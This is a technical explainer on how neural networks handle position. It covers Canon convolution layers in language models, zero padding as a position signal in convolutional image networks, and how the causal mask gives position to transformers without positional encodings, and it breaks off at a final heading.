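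The main tests were harder. In one of them, Depo, the model received a shuffled list of arrows that form a cycle, such as b→c, c→a, a→b, and had to name the item a certain number of steps after another. In this example, the item two steps after "a" is "c". The model had to answer without writing down the steps in between. In other tasks, it had to trace all the dependencies of an item in a graph, store facts from invented biographies, do arithmetic modulo 23, and generate sequences from a nested grammar.

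The models had 8 or 12 layers and vectors of 512 or 768 numbers. On each task, models with and without Canon saw the same data in the same order for the same number of steps, and Allen-Zhu reported the best result from several learning rates. Most tasks came in three sizes, so the results are less likely to be due to one lucky run.

On Depo with up to eight steps, a transformer with RoPE was almost always wrong at four steps. With all four Canon layers added, it was right more than half the time at eight. In a variant where each item's name took five to seven tokens, the model without Canon layers failed completely, while the model with them reached high accuracy at 16 steps. Allen-Zhu notes that an arrow between two such names spans many more tokens than the four-token window, although stacked layers reach further than one window.

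Gains on the other tasks were smaller. Models with Canon handled about 30% larger dependency graphs and arithmetic expressions, and stored 10–15% more facts when each biography appeared only 100 times. The benefit depended on how hard the task was for the model. On graphs of up to 70 items, Canon raised the smallest model's accuracy from 42% to 84%, but the largest model scored 92% with or without it. With up to 110 items, the largest model improved from 53% to 65%.

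### Models without positional encodings

NoPE models, which scored close to zero on these tasks without Canon, improved the most. With Canon, they roughly matched models that had both RoPE and Canon, and did slightly better on Depo. They remained weaker on the nested grammar, where relations between distant tokens matter more.

This fits the finding by Barbero and colleagues about single NoPE heads, since the convolution supplies the local order that such a head lacks. NoPE models with Canon also did much better than models with ALiBi or a version of ALiBi that limits some heads to a short window of recent tokens.

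Combining Canon with RoPE on only a quarter of the dimensions gave the best results, beating both full RoPE and NoPE. Canon therefore seems to provide much of the information about where nearby tokens are, while a little RoPE helps with longer distances.

### A trillion tokens of text

The advantage was hard to find in ordinary text at first. Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Canon raised NoPE models to the level of RoPE models but made no clear difference to models that already had RoPE. Changing only the random seed moved scores by 1–3 points on most standard benchmarks and by up to 4 on one.

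The follow-up, Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025), trained on at least ten times as much text. It covers 64 training runs at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, nearly all on one trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a filtered and partly rewritten collection of web pages. Because each run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000, Allen-Zhu tried two or three learning rates for each model instead of repeating runs with different random seeds.

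Sixteen runs compared a standard transformer with one that had Canon at all four places. In every setting, even the worst Canon run had a higher average over 13 benchmarks than the best standard run. Canon raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, from 44.5 to 47.0 at 1.3 billion parameters, from 53.2 to 56.1 at 3 billion and from 60.6 to 62.4 at 8 billion. The largest Canon model reached the standard model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. The reductions at the smaller sizes were 32% and 25%, so they did not clearly shrink as models grew, though the estimate for the smallest model varies widely with the exact target score.

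The other 48 runs used models that replace attention with a fixed-size memory updated at every token. These were Mamba2 and improved versions of two related designs, gated linear attention (GLA5) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN2). All three already have a short convolution at the inputs to the memory, so Allen-Zhu added Canon only at the other three places. The table shows the average benchmark score without and with the added layers.

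| Model | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

GLA5 has the simplest memory of the three and gained the most from the extra Canon layers. GDN2 corrects its existing memory before adding to it. It outscored GLA5 at every size without the Canon layers, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other with them. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of what the more elaborate designs add amounts to local mixing. That seems plausible on these benchmarks, although GDN2 kept a one-point lead on MMLU at the largest size. Mamba2 gained little, and its MMLU score fell by more than two points at the smallest size.

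The four Canon layers add at most 0.15% to a transformer's parameters. A simple implementation slowed training by about 13%, which would turn a 30% saving in tokens into about a 20% saving in time. Later code that merges each convolution with a neighbouring operation reduced the slowdown to 2.1–3.3% in a test on a 4-billion-parameter transformer. Two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since included short convolutions on their keys and on the outputs of attention and the MLP. Their designers evidently consider the slowdown worthwhile, but adoption is weaker evidence of a benefit than a matched comparison.

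### How far the results go

In the large transformer comparison, the standard model used full RoPE, while the Canon model added convolution and used RoPE on only a quarter of the dimensions, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to convolution alone. This matters especially for a test in which Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years through 4,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and asked for one of them. At 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy was 39.8% for the standard transformer and 93.1% for the Canon version. With the question and the five statements included, the prompt could exceed the 4,096 tokens used in training, and reducing RoPE is known to help with longer texts.

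The models without attention avoid this problem because they have no explicit positional encoding to change. Their gains therefore come from the extra convolutions, but at 8 billion parameters those gains averaged 0.4 points or less. At that size, GLA5 still reached its earlier MMLU score with 24% fewer tokens, so part of the benefit may be faster learning, which a final score can understate.

Ordinary training also did not reproduce the large gains on multi-step tasks. Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, then three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining two statements. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Most models stayed close to that, and the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached only about 50%, with or without Canon. The synthetic tasks had provided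 many examples of the skill, whereas web text apparently contains too few for models to learn it.

Within these limits, the experiments are good evidence that small, shared, local filters are useful in text as well as in images. The filters improved several architectures, and the matched synthetic tests separated the effect of the convolution from the effects of other changes.

### What happens to the attention heads

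A natural explanation is that the convolution handles local copying, so attention heads can do other work, but neither Canon paper measured whether this happens. Allen-Zhu left interpretability out of the first paper to concentrate on comparing architectures. In the second, Allen-Zhu writes that attention "need not be spent" on this local step, but measured only accuracy, loss and running time, not what individual heads do.

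The success of reduced RoPE is the best indirect evidence that short convolutions take over some of the local processing done by attention heads. Heads that attend to a fixed offset depend on RoPE's rotations, so if a model improves with most of those rotations removed, its heads probably do less local processing. However, the heads might still copy information from neighbouring tokens, with the convolution duplicating it.

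Other results suggest that freed heads are at most part of the explanation. If the convolution mainly replaced previous-token heads near the input, adding it to the first transformer layer alone should provide most of the benefit. On Depo this recovered only a small fraction of the gain, and least of all in NoPE models. A transformer with Canon in the other three places, but not on the queries, keys and values, also improved substantially. GLA5 and GDN2 gained too, although they have no attention heads to free. (A similar saving could occur in their memory, which would no longer have to hold the last few tokens.)

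Allen-Zhu instead attributes most of the gain to how models learn. On Depo, a model learns to take one step, then two, then more. To learn the later steps, its lower layers must keep details, often at other tokens, that were useless for the earlier ones. Training adjusts those layers by passing an error signal backward through the network. Attention can carry this signal to another token only once a head has learned to read from there, whereas a convolution connects neighbours from the start of training. In some runs, the learning curves for one step were almost identical with and without Canon, while those for two or more steps differed greatly, as the explanation predicts. Saving one attention layer would not easily explain this pattern. The evidence is indirect, because it consists of learning curves and comparisons between variants.

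Researchers could test this directly by training matched models with and without the convolution and counting the fixed-offset heads in each, for instance with the measure Cheng and colleagues used for slash patterns. If the Canon model had fewer, they would still need to find out what its remaining heads do instead and whether removing those heads eliminates the improvement.

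## Zero padding and absolute position in convolutional networks

A Canon layer fills in zeros where its window extends past the start of a text. Most convolutional image networks also add zeros beyond all four edges of every grid, which is called zero padding. Without it, a 3×3 kernel would fit only at locations with neighbours on every side, and each layer would shrink the grid by two rows and two columns. Engineers added the zeros to keep the grid's size constant, but the zeros also let a location's activations depend on where it lies in the image, even though the weights are the same everywhere.

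### How the edge leaves a mark

Take a long row of ones and a kernel with weights $(1,1,1)$, so that each output is the sum of a cell and its two neighbours. The first cell has no left neighbour, so a zero takes its place and the sum is 2 instead of 3. Applying the same kernel again and again gives these values at the left end of the row:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
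| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 27 |

When the input is uniform, differences between locations in the output can only come from the zero padding at the edge. These differences spread inward by one cell per layer, and strides carry them further, so they can reach every location after a moderate number of layers.

The padding's effect is weak at the furthest cell it reaches. After $n$ layers, this is cell $n$, which holds $3^n-1$ instead of $3^n$ because only one of the $3^n$ paths back through the layers ends outside the row. After ten layers the difference is one part in 59,049. A trained network can use its nonlinearity to keep the effect much stronger. Subtracting the first layer's values from 3 and applying a ReLU gives $(1,0,0,\dots)$, which is nonzero only at the edge. A kernel that copies each cell's left neighbour then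 moves this 1 inward without shrinking it.

An all-black image may contain only zeros, which would hide the padding from the first layer. But layers usually add a learned constant to their outputs, so the second layer's input is no longer zero and its padding stands out. Circular padding, by contrast, joins the two ends of the row into a ring. Every sum in the first layer is then 3, and the convolution is exactly equivariant to shifts around the ring. (In language models, the causal mask can create a comparable effect at the start of a text.)

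### Reading position out of a trained network

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether trained networks contain such marks. They froze two image classifiers, VGG16 and a 152-layer ResNet, and trained a small read-out on their activations. The read-out was a single 3×3 convolution without padding, so it added no zeros that could reveal position. It took activations from five depths of the network, resized to 28×28, and was trained to output the same target map for every photograph. One target brightened steadily from left to right, another brightened from top to bottom, a third was brightest in the centre and faded outward, and two others had repeated stripes.

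The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted map puts all locations in the right order and 0 if it is unrelated to the target. For the left-to-right target, the read-out scored 0.74 on VGG16 and 0.93 on the ResNet, but only 0.01 when applied directly to the photographs. The ResNet's score was 0.99 on plain white and plain black images, so it can't have depended on what the pictures showed. Scores for striped targets were lower, between 0.37 and 0.53.

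Position was also easier to read from deeper layers. When it was read from one depth of VGG16 at a time, the score rose from 0.10 at the first depth to 0.66 at the fifth, as expected if the effect of padding spreads inward from the border. Deeper layers have more channels, which could explain part of the rise, but the score also increased between the last two depths, which have the same number of channels.

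Islam and colleagues then added zero padding one or two pixels wide to the read-out applied directly to photographs. In a separate test, they removed all padding from VGG16 but kept its trained weights.

| Network | Left-to-right target | Central spot |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out alone, no padding | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Read-out alone, one zero | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Read-out alone, two zeros | 0.40 | 0.38 |
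| VGG16 with padding | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| VGG16 without padding | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, object that removing the padding affects more than position information. It also shrinks VGG16's last grid from 7×7 locations to one, which would harm the network on almost any task. Their objection was to a related test, in which VGG16 did much worse without padding at finding the most striking object in a photograph and at labelling every pixel. The shrinkage may also have lowered the read-out's score, because stretching a single location over a 28×28 grid gives every cell the same value.

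A later study from the same group, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), avoids most of this problem by training a five-layer VGG with several kinds of padding that all preserve the grid size. The score for the left-to-right target was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding, 0.22 when the padding repeated the edge pixel, 0.21 when it reflected the image, and 0.20 without padding. Zero padding therefore provides position information beyond the benefit of preserving the grid size.

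The score for circular padding is surprising because this padding has no edge. Islam and colleagues suggest that wrapping an image puts unrelated pixels next to each other, such as the left and right sides of a street, and that the network can detect the seam. If so, the position information comes from the photograph, and a plain white image would provide none.

Some channels specialise in detecting the border. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched for them in three pretrained classifiers, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). A border of zeros resembles a straight edge, so ordinary edge detectors also respond to it. To exclude those detectors, the researchers compared each channel's values in the outermost rows and columns with its most extreme values elsewhere. About 2% of the channels with kernels of 3×3 or larger passed the test, and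 about three quarters of these responded to only one of the four borders. A slightly looser cutoff raised the count in ResNet-50 from 81 to 193.

When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced the zeros with reflected pixels, the channels they examined closely no longer responded differently at the border. With zero padding, one of these channels had unusual values in the second row from the top, where its 3×3 kernel doesn't touch the padding. The signal must have come from an earlier layer, as it does for the second cell in the worked example.

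### The same patch in two corners

The read-out shows that position is available, but a classifier might still ignore it. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network to tell whether the same patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image. The network had one 5×5 kernel with zero padding, a ReLU, and global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in the grid. It was always right, even though convolution is supposed to be equivariant to translation and the maximum is invariant to it, which should have left the network guessing.

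For example, suppose a kernel copies each cell's right neighbour, so $y_i=x_{i+1}$. In a row of four cells, a bright cell at the right end, $(0,0,0,1)$, gives $(0,0,1,0)$, whose maximum is 1. A bright cell at the left end, $(1,0,0,0)$, gives $(0,0,0,0)$, because its copy would land outside the row, where there is no output. The maximum is then 0, so the network can tell the two cases apart.

To measure how far this effect reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56×56 pixels, placed them in opposite corners of a black square, and added black borders of up to 512 pixels on every side. Networks with random, frozen kernels could locate the photograph only when it was fairly close to the edge. Networks with kernels pretrained on ImageNet could locate it further from the edge, and networks trained on the task itself could do so at the greatest distances. An 18-layer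 ResNet succeeded 128 pixels from the edge, while a network with a receptive field of 33 pixels failed at long distances. In a standard 224×224 image, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can cover the entire image.

Kayhan and van Gemert propose full convolution as a remedy. It adds enough zeros for the output to extend past the input on every side, so no copy is lost. For a kernel of width three, it adds two zeros at each end of the row instead of one, and the row grows by two cells per layer. In the example, both bright cells then give a maximum of 1.

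The options were compared on a task in which absolute position should not matter. A small network had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left, so the network could use vertical position instead. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it.

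| Border handling | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding, the network relied almost entirely on the shortcut. With full convolution or circular padding, the two scores were identical, as expected if height has no effect. Circular padding did worse overall, probably because a block near one side can wrap around and appear on the other side of its partner.

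The result without padding does not contradict the read-out experiments, in which removing the padding also removed much of the position information, because the two tests measure different things. The read-out detects differences between locations on the grid. On a row of ones, the kernel $(1,1,1)$ without padding gives 3 everywhere, so the outputs do not distinguish one location from another. Ordinary zero padding gives $2,3,3,\dots$, where one output near the edge differs from 3. Full convolution, which pads each end with two zeros, gives $1,2,3,3,\dots$, where two outputs differ. This agrees with the higher read-out score for padding with two zeros.

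Kayhan and van Gemert instead measure whether an object's effect on the output changes when the object moves. Without padding, a kernel of width three uses the first cell of a row once, the second twice and most others three times, so an object near the edge has less influence. With zero padding the counts are $2,3,3,\dots$, and with full convolution, which adds more zeros, every cell is used three times. More zeros can therefore make the border easier to detect while making the response to an object depend less on its location.

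### Position after global pooling

Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with its average. This removes the locations, but different channels can still encode different positions. If one channel responds to objects on the left and another to objects on the right, their averages still show which side the object was on.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this by placing small photographs on a black grid of up to 7×7 squares. They trained an 18-layer ResNet to identify which square held the photograph. Its last layer had one channel per square, and each channel's average was the score for that square. The network identified the correct square every time. In a second network, they randomly shuffled the averages before a final classification layer, so the network could no longer rely on the order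 of the channels. On the 7×7 grid, accuracy fell to 21%, compared with 2% for guessing. When the task was to recognise the object, the shuffled network reached 70%, compared with 82% for the ordinary one.

The location network also performed perfectly when the padding reflected the image or repeated its edge pixels. Position information can therefore come from sources other than zeros, as the results without padding also suggest.

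These networks learned to encode location because the task required it. To test whether an ordinary model depends on channels that encode location, Islam and colleagues used a network trained for semantic segmentation, which means labeling every pixel, on street scenes. They ranked its 2,048 pooled channels by how much each changed when the image was mirrored, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. They scored the network by the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, with 100 as a perfect match. Zeroing the top 500 channels lowered the score from 74.0 to 64.7, while zeroing 500 random ones lowered it only to 70.5. Mirroring also reverses asymmetric shapes, so the ranking could have picked out channels that respond to direction, but the pattern was similar when they also mirrored the kernels to compute the ranking.

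Pooling also seems to affect the weights of the layers before it. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) visualized the weights of the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, and nearly all the images consisted of horizontal stripes. *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the same series, describes such stripes in the last few layers of models that end with global average pooling.

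In a striped kernel, the weights vary from row to row but hardly at all within a row. Vertical position is informative in photographs, where the sky tends to be at the top and furniture at the bottom. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes preserve some of this vertical information before pooling discards the locations.

They tested the idea on a simplified network that reliably develops stripes. Training it on photographs rotated by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, so they come from the data rather than a software error. The stripes disappeared when they removed the pooling, which gave the final classification layer a separate weight for every location, but this also gave that layer 49 times as many weights and made the network overfit. When they averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but remained in the one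 before it, which is harder to explain.

Removing the pooling had the same effect in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19. The evidence linking the stripes to pooling is therefore good but not uniform, and their purpose is still a hypothesis. A striped kernel also measures height relative to its own centre, whereas padding provides distance from the border. The two are hard to separate in InceptionV1's last grid, which is so small (7×7) that a 5×5 kernel overlaps the padding at 40 of the 49 locations.

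### Whether to remove the signal

Kayhan and van Gemert regard the position signal mainly as a defect, because a network trained on an object in one place should be able to recognise it in another. Their best evidence comes from small datasets, where each object appears in few different places. With 50 training images per ImageNet class, full convolution raised a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. With all the training images, it made little difference. On a dataset of about 13,000 short videos of human actions, the gain ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the network's depth.

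Full convolution also made predictions more stable when the image shifted. The 34-layer ResNet's predictions for two random shifts of an image matched 90.1% of the time, up from 87.6%. These results support the argument, but full convolution also enlarges the grids and gives pixels near the edge more influence, which may explain part of the improvement. Full convolution slowed training of the 50-layer ResNet by 15%.

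Texture recognition is another task in which position should be irrelevant. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a 50-layer ResNet classified photographs of ground surfaces with 85.0% accuracy when its padding reflected the image and 81.7% when it used zeros. Zeros did slightly better for labelling street scenes, where the road is nearly always at the bottom. They scored 74.0 overall, compared with 73.9 for reflection, and 72.6 compared with 71.9 in the outermost 5% of the image. Without padding the overall score was 69.1, so most of the benefit came from using padding of either kind.

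Position can help more when the image itself is hard to interpret. Murase and colleagues trained networks to outline lungs and hearts in chest X-rays, where the organs are always in similar places, and added two input channels containing each pixel's coordinates. The coordinates raised a four-layer network's score from just above 0.5 to about 0.9 on a measure of overlap with a maximum of 1. They didn't improve a larger network's results on clean images, but they made it more robust to noise. Zero padding also made the larger network more robust to noise than reflection padding did, though the two were equally good on clean images.

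Image generation gives a clearer reason to keep the signal. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied networks that generate images by starting with noise and removing it step by step. In their theory, each small patch moves toward similar patches in the training images. Zero padding restricts which training patches it can match near a border, so a patch in a corner can only move toward patches from the same corner. The theory closely predicted the individual images that trained networks produced. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with circular padding, its outputs looked more like a texture of pen strokes and less like separate digits.

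In networks that generated 32×32 images of faces, the receptive field determined how far from the border a location could still use it as a cue to position. In one network, every location could draw on the whole image, and Kamb and Ganguli predicted its outputs best by assuming that each location had its exact coordinates. This network produced more coherent faces than one with a 17×17 receptive field, in which only locations near the border could use it.

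The two sides disagree less than the words "defect" and "signal" suggest. Kayhan and van Gemert say that a network should use location when it really helps distinguish the classes, and they object mainly to relying on accidental correlations in small datasets. Removing the signal would still not make a typical network fully equivariant. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) explains that common layers also break the symmetry through aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail in it.

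Zero padding remains the usual choice in 2026. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) compares it with circular padding on small photographs and finds that the best learning rate changes with depth in much the same way, which gives engineers little reason to switch. Some designers now rely on the position signal from zero padding. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone controller that performs about equally well without an explicit encoding of direction, and attributes this to that signal. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require testing the controller with another kind of padding.

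When the data have a known boundary, engineers can match the padding to it. *Deep Learning for Joint Narrowband Interference Cancellation and Soft Demodulation* (2026) uses circular padding for radio signals whose frequencies wrap around, because zeros would create a false edge. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) uses circular padding at the left and right of a simulated material and zeros at the top, where the simulated quantities are expected to be close to zero. A photograph has no such boundary, because its edges depend on where someone pointed the camera. For photographs, the better padding therefore depends on whether objects will appear in the same places in use as in training.

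## The causal mask and position in models without positional encodings

The causal mask marks the start of a text, much as zero padding marks the border of an image. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens and the thousandth to a thousand. In a language model with no positional encoding (NoPE), any information about position has to come from this boundary.

### Language models without encodings

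In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model that differed only in how they encoded position. They did the same with a model that fills in missing words and has no causal mask. The table gives each model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better. The two columns are not comparable because they measure performance on different tasks.

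| Encoding | Next token, causal mask | Missing word, no mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sines and cosines | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

With the mask, leaving out the encoding cost almost nothing compared with a learned one. Without the mask, training failed. (The small BERT that Chang and colleagues trained without positions did well on most classification tasks, but predicting a particular missing word evidently needs more than the set of words around it.)

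The NoPE model was slightly worse than the others in every setting. Its gap to the sine-and-cosine version narrowed from 0.66 at 125 million parameters to 0.17 at 1.3 billion. Its gap to ALiBi widened with text length, from 0.33 for texts of 256 tokens to 0.81 for texts of 2,048.

To test whether the NoPE model had learned positions, Haviv and colleagues trained probes, small networks that took one token's vector from one layer and predicted the token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The probe did no better than chance in the first layer, but its predictions became informative within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as a probe on the model with learned encodings. Its accuracy declined further into the text.

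A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so they also shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly depends on order, but shuffling breaks up every phrase, so loss would also rise for a model that used only which tokens were close together. The test is therefore weak evidence that the model uses absolute positions.

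The basic result is older than many later papers assumed. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, points out that a 2019 study by Irie and others had already trained language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without positional encodings, and that these did slightly better than models with sinusoidal encodings. The first layer of the models without encodings attended mainly to the current token, and the second attended evenly to the whole context.

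### Counting by averaging

With a single masked layer, the order of the earlier tokens does not affect the last token's output, as in the earlier example with three numbers, but it does once there is a second layer. Irie gives this as the reason language models with several layers can do without a positional encoding.

Sensitivity to order does not yet give a token its position number. The simplest way to get one is a head that attends evenly to everything it can reach. Suppose the text begins with a start token, as it does in many language models, and the head copies a value of 1 from that token and 0 from all others. Position $t$ then receives

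$$y_t=\frac1t\,(1+0+\dots+0)=\frac1t$$

Position 2 receives 0.5 and position 3 receives 0.333, which are easy to tell apart. Position 1,000 receives 0.001 and position 1,001 receives 0.000999. In general, neighbouring values differ by

$$\frac1t-\frac1{t+1}=\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$$

which is one sixth at position 2 and about one millionth at position 1,000. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, the values for positions 1,000 and 1,001 round to the same number.

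*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves two theorems based on this idea. With suitable weights, the first layer of a NoPE model can recover every token's absolute position, and later layers can use it to make attention depend on relative position. The theorems show that such weights exist, but a model may not be able to learn them. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) argues that a signal of $1/t$ is weaker than an explicit encoding. With that signal, even attending from each token to the one before it would require weights that grow rapidly with the length of the text.

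The smaller the gap, the larger those weights must be. To score one position 5 points higher than its neighbour using only this signal, a head must multiply the signal by 30 at positions 2 and 3, and by about 5 million at positions 1,000 and 1,001. A NoPE model can therefore count accurately near the start of a text but only roughly after that, which fits the pattern of errors Haviv and colleagues found with their probes.

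The calculation also depends on the start token being different from the rest. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, prove that if all the tokens in a text are identical, every attention head in a NoPE model attends evenly and every position has the same output. This is because attention weights add up to one, and an average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. A convolutional network with zero padding can detect position even in a plain white image, because a convolution adds up its inputs and the sum is smaller at the edge, where some of them are zeros.

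### Shrinking variance

Ordinary texts contain different tokens, so averaging over them leaves information about position even without a marker. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, using an untrained network with random weights. They fed it random vectors instead of text, so that neither meaning nor learning could contribute. A probe could still recover positions from the network's layers, and did better the more layers the network had.

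At the start of training, the weights are so small that all attention scores are close to zero and every head attends almost evenly. The output at position $m$ is then an average of $m$ unrelated vectors. Their entries partly cancel, and the more vectors there are, the more they cancel. With vectors of $d$ numbers and random weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of each output entry is

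$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

For the values Chi and colleagues used, $d=768$ and $\sigma=0.02$, this is about 0.094 at position 1 and 0.0002 at position 512.

The positional signal remains after the normalisation step that rescales each vector to a standard size before the next layer. The vector is the sum of the token's own embedding and the attention output, and only the attention output shrinks at later positions. Its variance is about 236 times that of the embedding at position 1 and less than half that of the embedding at position 512. Rescaling the sum does not change this ratio.

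The same formula explains why the missing-word model failed. Without a mask, every position averages over the whole text, so the variance is the same everywhere. The formula also suggests why late positions are hard to read, since the variance hardly changes there. An estimate of variance from the 768 numbers in one vector is typically off by at least about 5%, which shifts the estimated position by one or two positions at position 20 but by 20 or more at position 400.

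Training could have removed the effect, so Chi and colleagues looked for it in a NoPE language model trained on web text. In the lowest layer, attention was still spread fairly evenly, and the variance fell with position much as the formula predicts. In higher layers, the variance deviated from the formula, presumably because the heads there had learned to attend to tokens based on their content.

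### Similar neighbours

Averaging also makes the vectors at nearby positions similar. Of the ten vectors in the average at position 10, nine are also in the average at position 9, but only five are in the average at position 5. For unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions $j<i$ is $\sqrt{j/i}$, which is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10 and 0.71 for positions 5 and 10.

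In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) measured how well this similarity orders the tokens. For each position, they took pairs of earlier positions and counted how often the closer one had the more similar vector, which would be 50% by chance. They trained small six-layer NoPE models on tasks that need positions, such as adding three-digit numbers and reversing a string of digits, with inputs of at most 22 tokens.

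The score was around 50% in the token embeddings. After one layer of causal attention, it was 97–99% in untrained models and 80–95% in trained ones. In the later layers of the trained models, it ranged from 76% to 99%. The score stayed near chance in models without a causal mask.

Zuo and colleagues applied the same measure to the variance and found it less reliable after training. By the last layer, on the addition and ordering tasks, the variance ordered the tokens no better than chance. Probes given a vector's similarity to the last token's vector generally predicted position better than probes given the vector's variance. But every input in that comparison was 32 tokens long, so distance from the end determined the position. With texts of varying length, the similarity would give only the position relative to the last token.

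The two studies also got different results for untrained networks. Chi and colleagues could read positions from the vectors themselves. Zuo and colleagues, who used other inputs and tested their probe on digits it had not seen in training, could do so only poorly. They think neither signal fully explains their models, which often solved the tasks perfectly even though no probe recovered every position.

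### A preference for the beginning

A model may have some information about position without being able to use every position a task requires. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small retrieval task in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. The model received eight items, each followed by a label, and then a ninth item that matched one of the eight. It had to give the matching item's label. In the training data, the match was always the first or last of the eight, with equal probability.

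They then tested each model on new items that appeared in two places with different labels, and recorded which place the model preferred. Two-layer models with sine and cosine encodings or with RoPE learned to favour both the beginning and the end. A model with only the causal mask learned to favour the beginning but not the end, and a model with neither a mask nor an encoding had no preference.

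Wu and colleagues argue that if the mask let a model imitate any positional encoding, the model should have learned the last position as easily as the first. They think the mask only creates a bias toward the beginning of the sequence. Early tokens contribute to later ones both directly and through every token in between, so their influence accumulates from layer to layer. In the limit of infinite depth, the first token provides all of the context.

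The result is a good reason to doubt that models learn the weights in the two existence theorems, but it does not refute the theorems. The construction for absolute position relies on an MLP in the first layer, while the tested models had one attention head per layer and no MLP until after the last layer. The sequences also had no start token to count from. Larger NoPE language models evidently do learn something about recent tokens, since they could hardly predict text so well otherwise.

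### Absolute position in models with RoPE

The mask also affects models that have an encoding. RoPE makes attention scores depend on distance alone, at least for fixed queries and keys, but the softmax then divides each score by a sum over all the tokens available. With scores $f(i-j)$, the attention weight is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i-1}e^{f(d)}}$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has $i$ terms, where $i$ is the position. If all scores are equal, for example, the previous token gets half the attention at position 2 and a tenth at position 10.

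Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for this effect in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They first predicted attention from distance alone, fitting a separate value for each distance, and then measured how much adding absolute position improved the prediction. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and about the same on random tokens as on Wikipedia text. It was largest in the first five tokens, about a quarter as large in the next seven, and minor beyond the first 25, where one more term hardly changes the softmax denominator.

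Removing the mask left between 9% and 35% of the effect. In the same comparison over the first five tokens, the mask accounted for 80% of the effect in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. The rest came from position-dependent information in the residual stream, part of which originates at the first token. These shares are approximate because removing the mask from a model trained with it also changes the model's activations.

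### Removing the encoding after training

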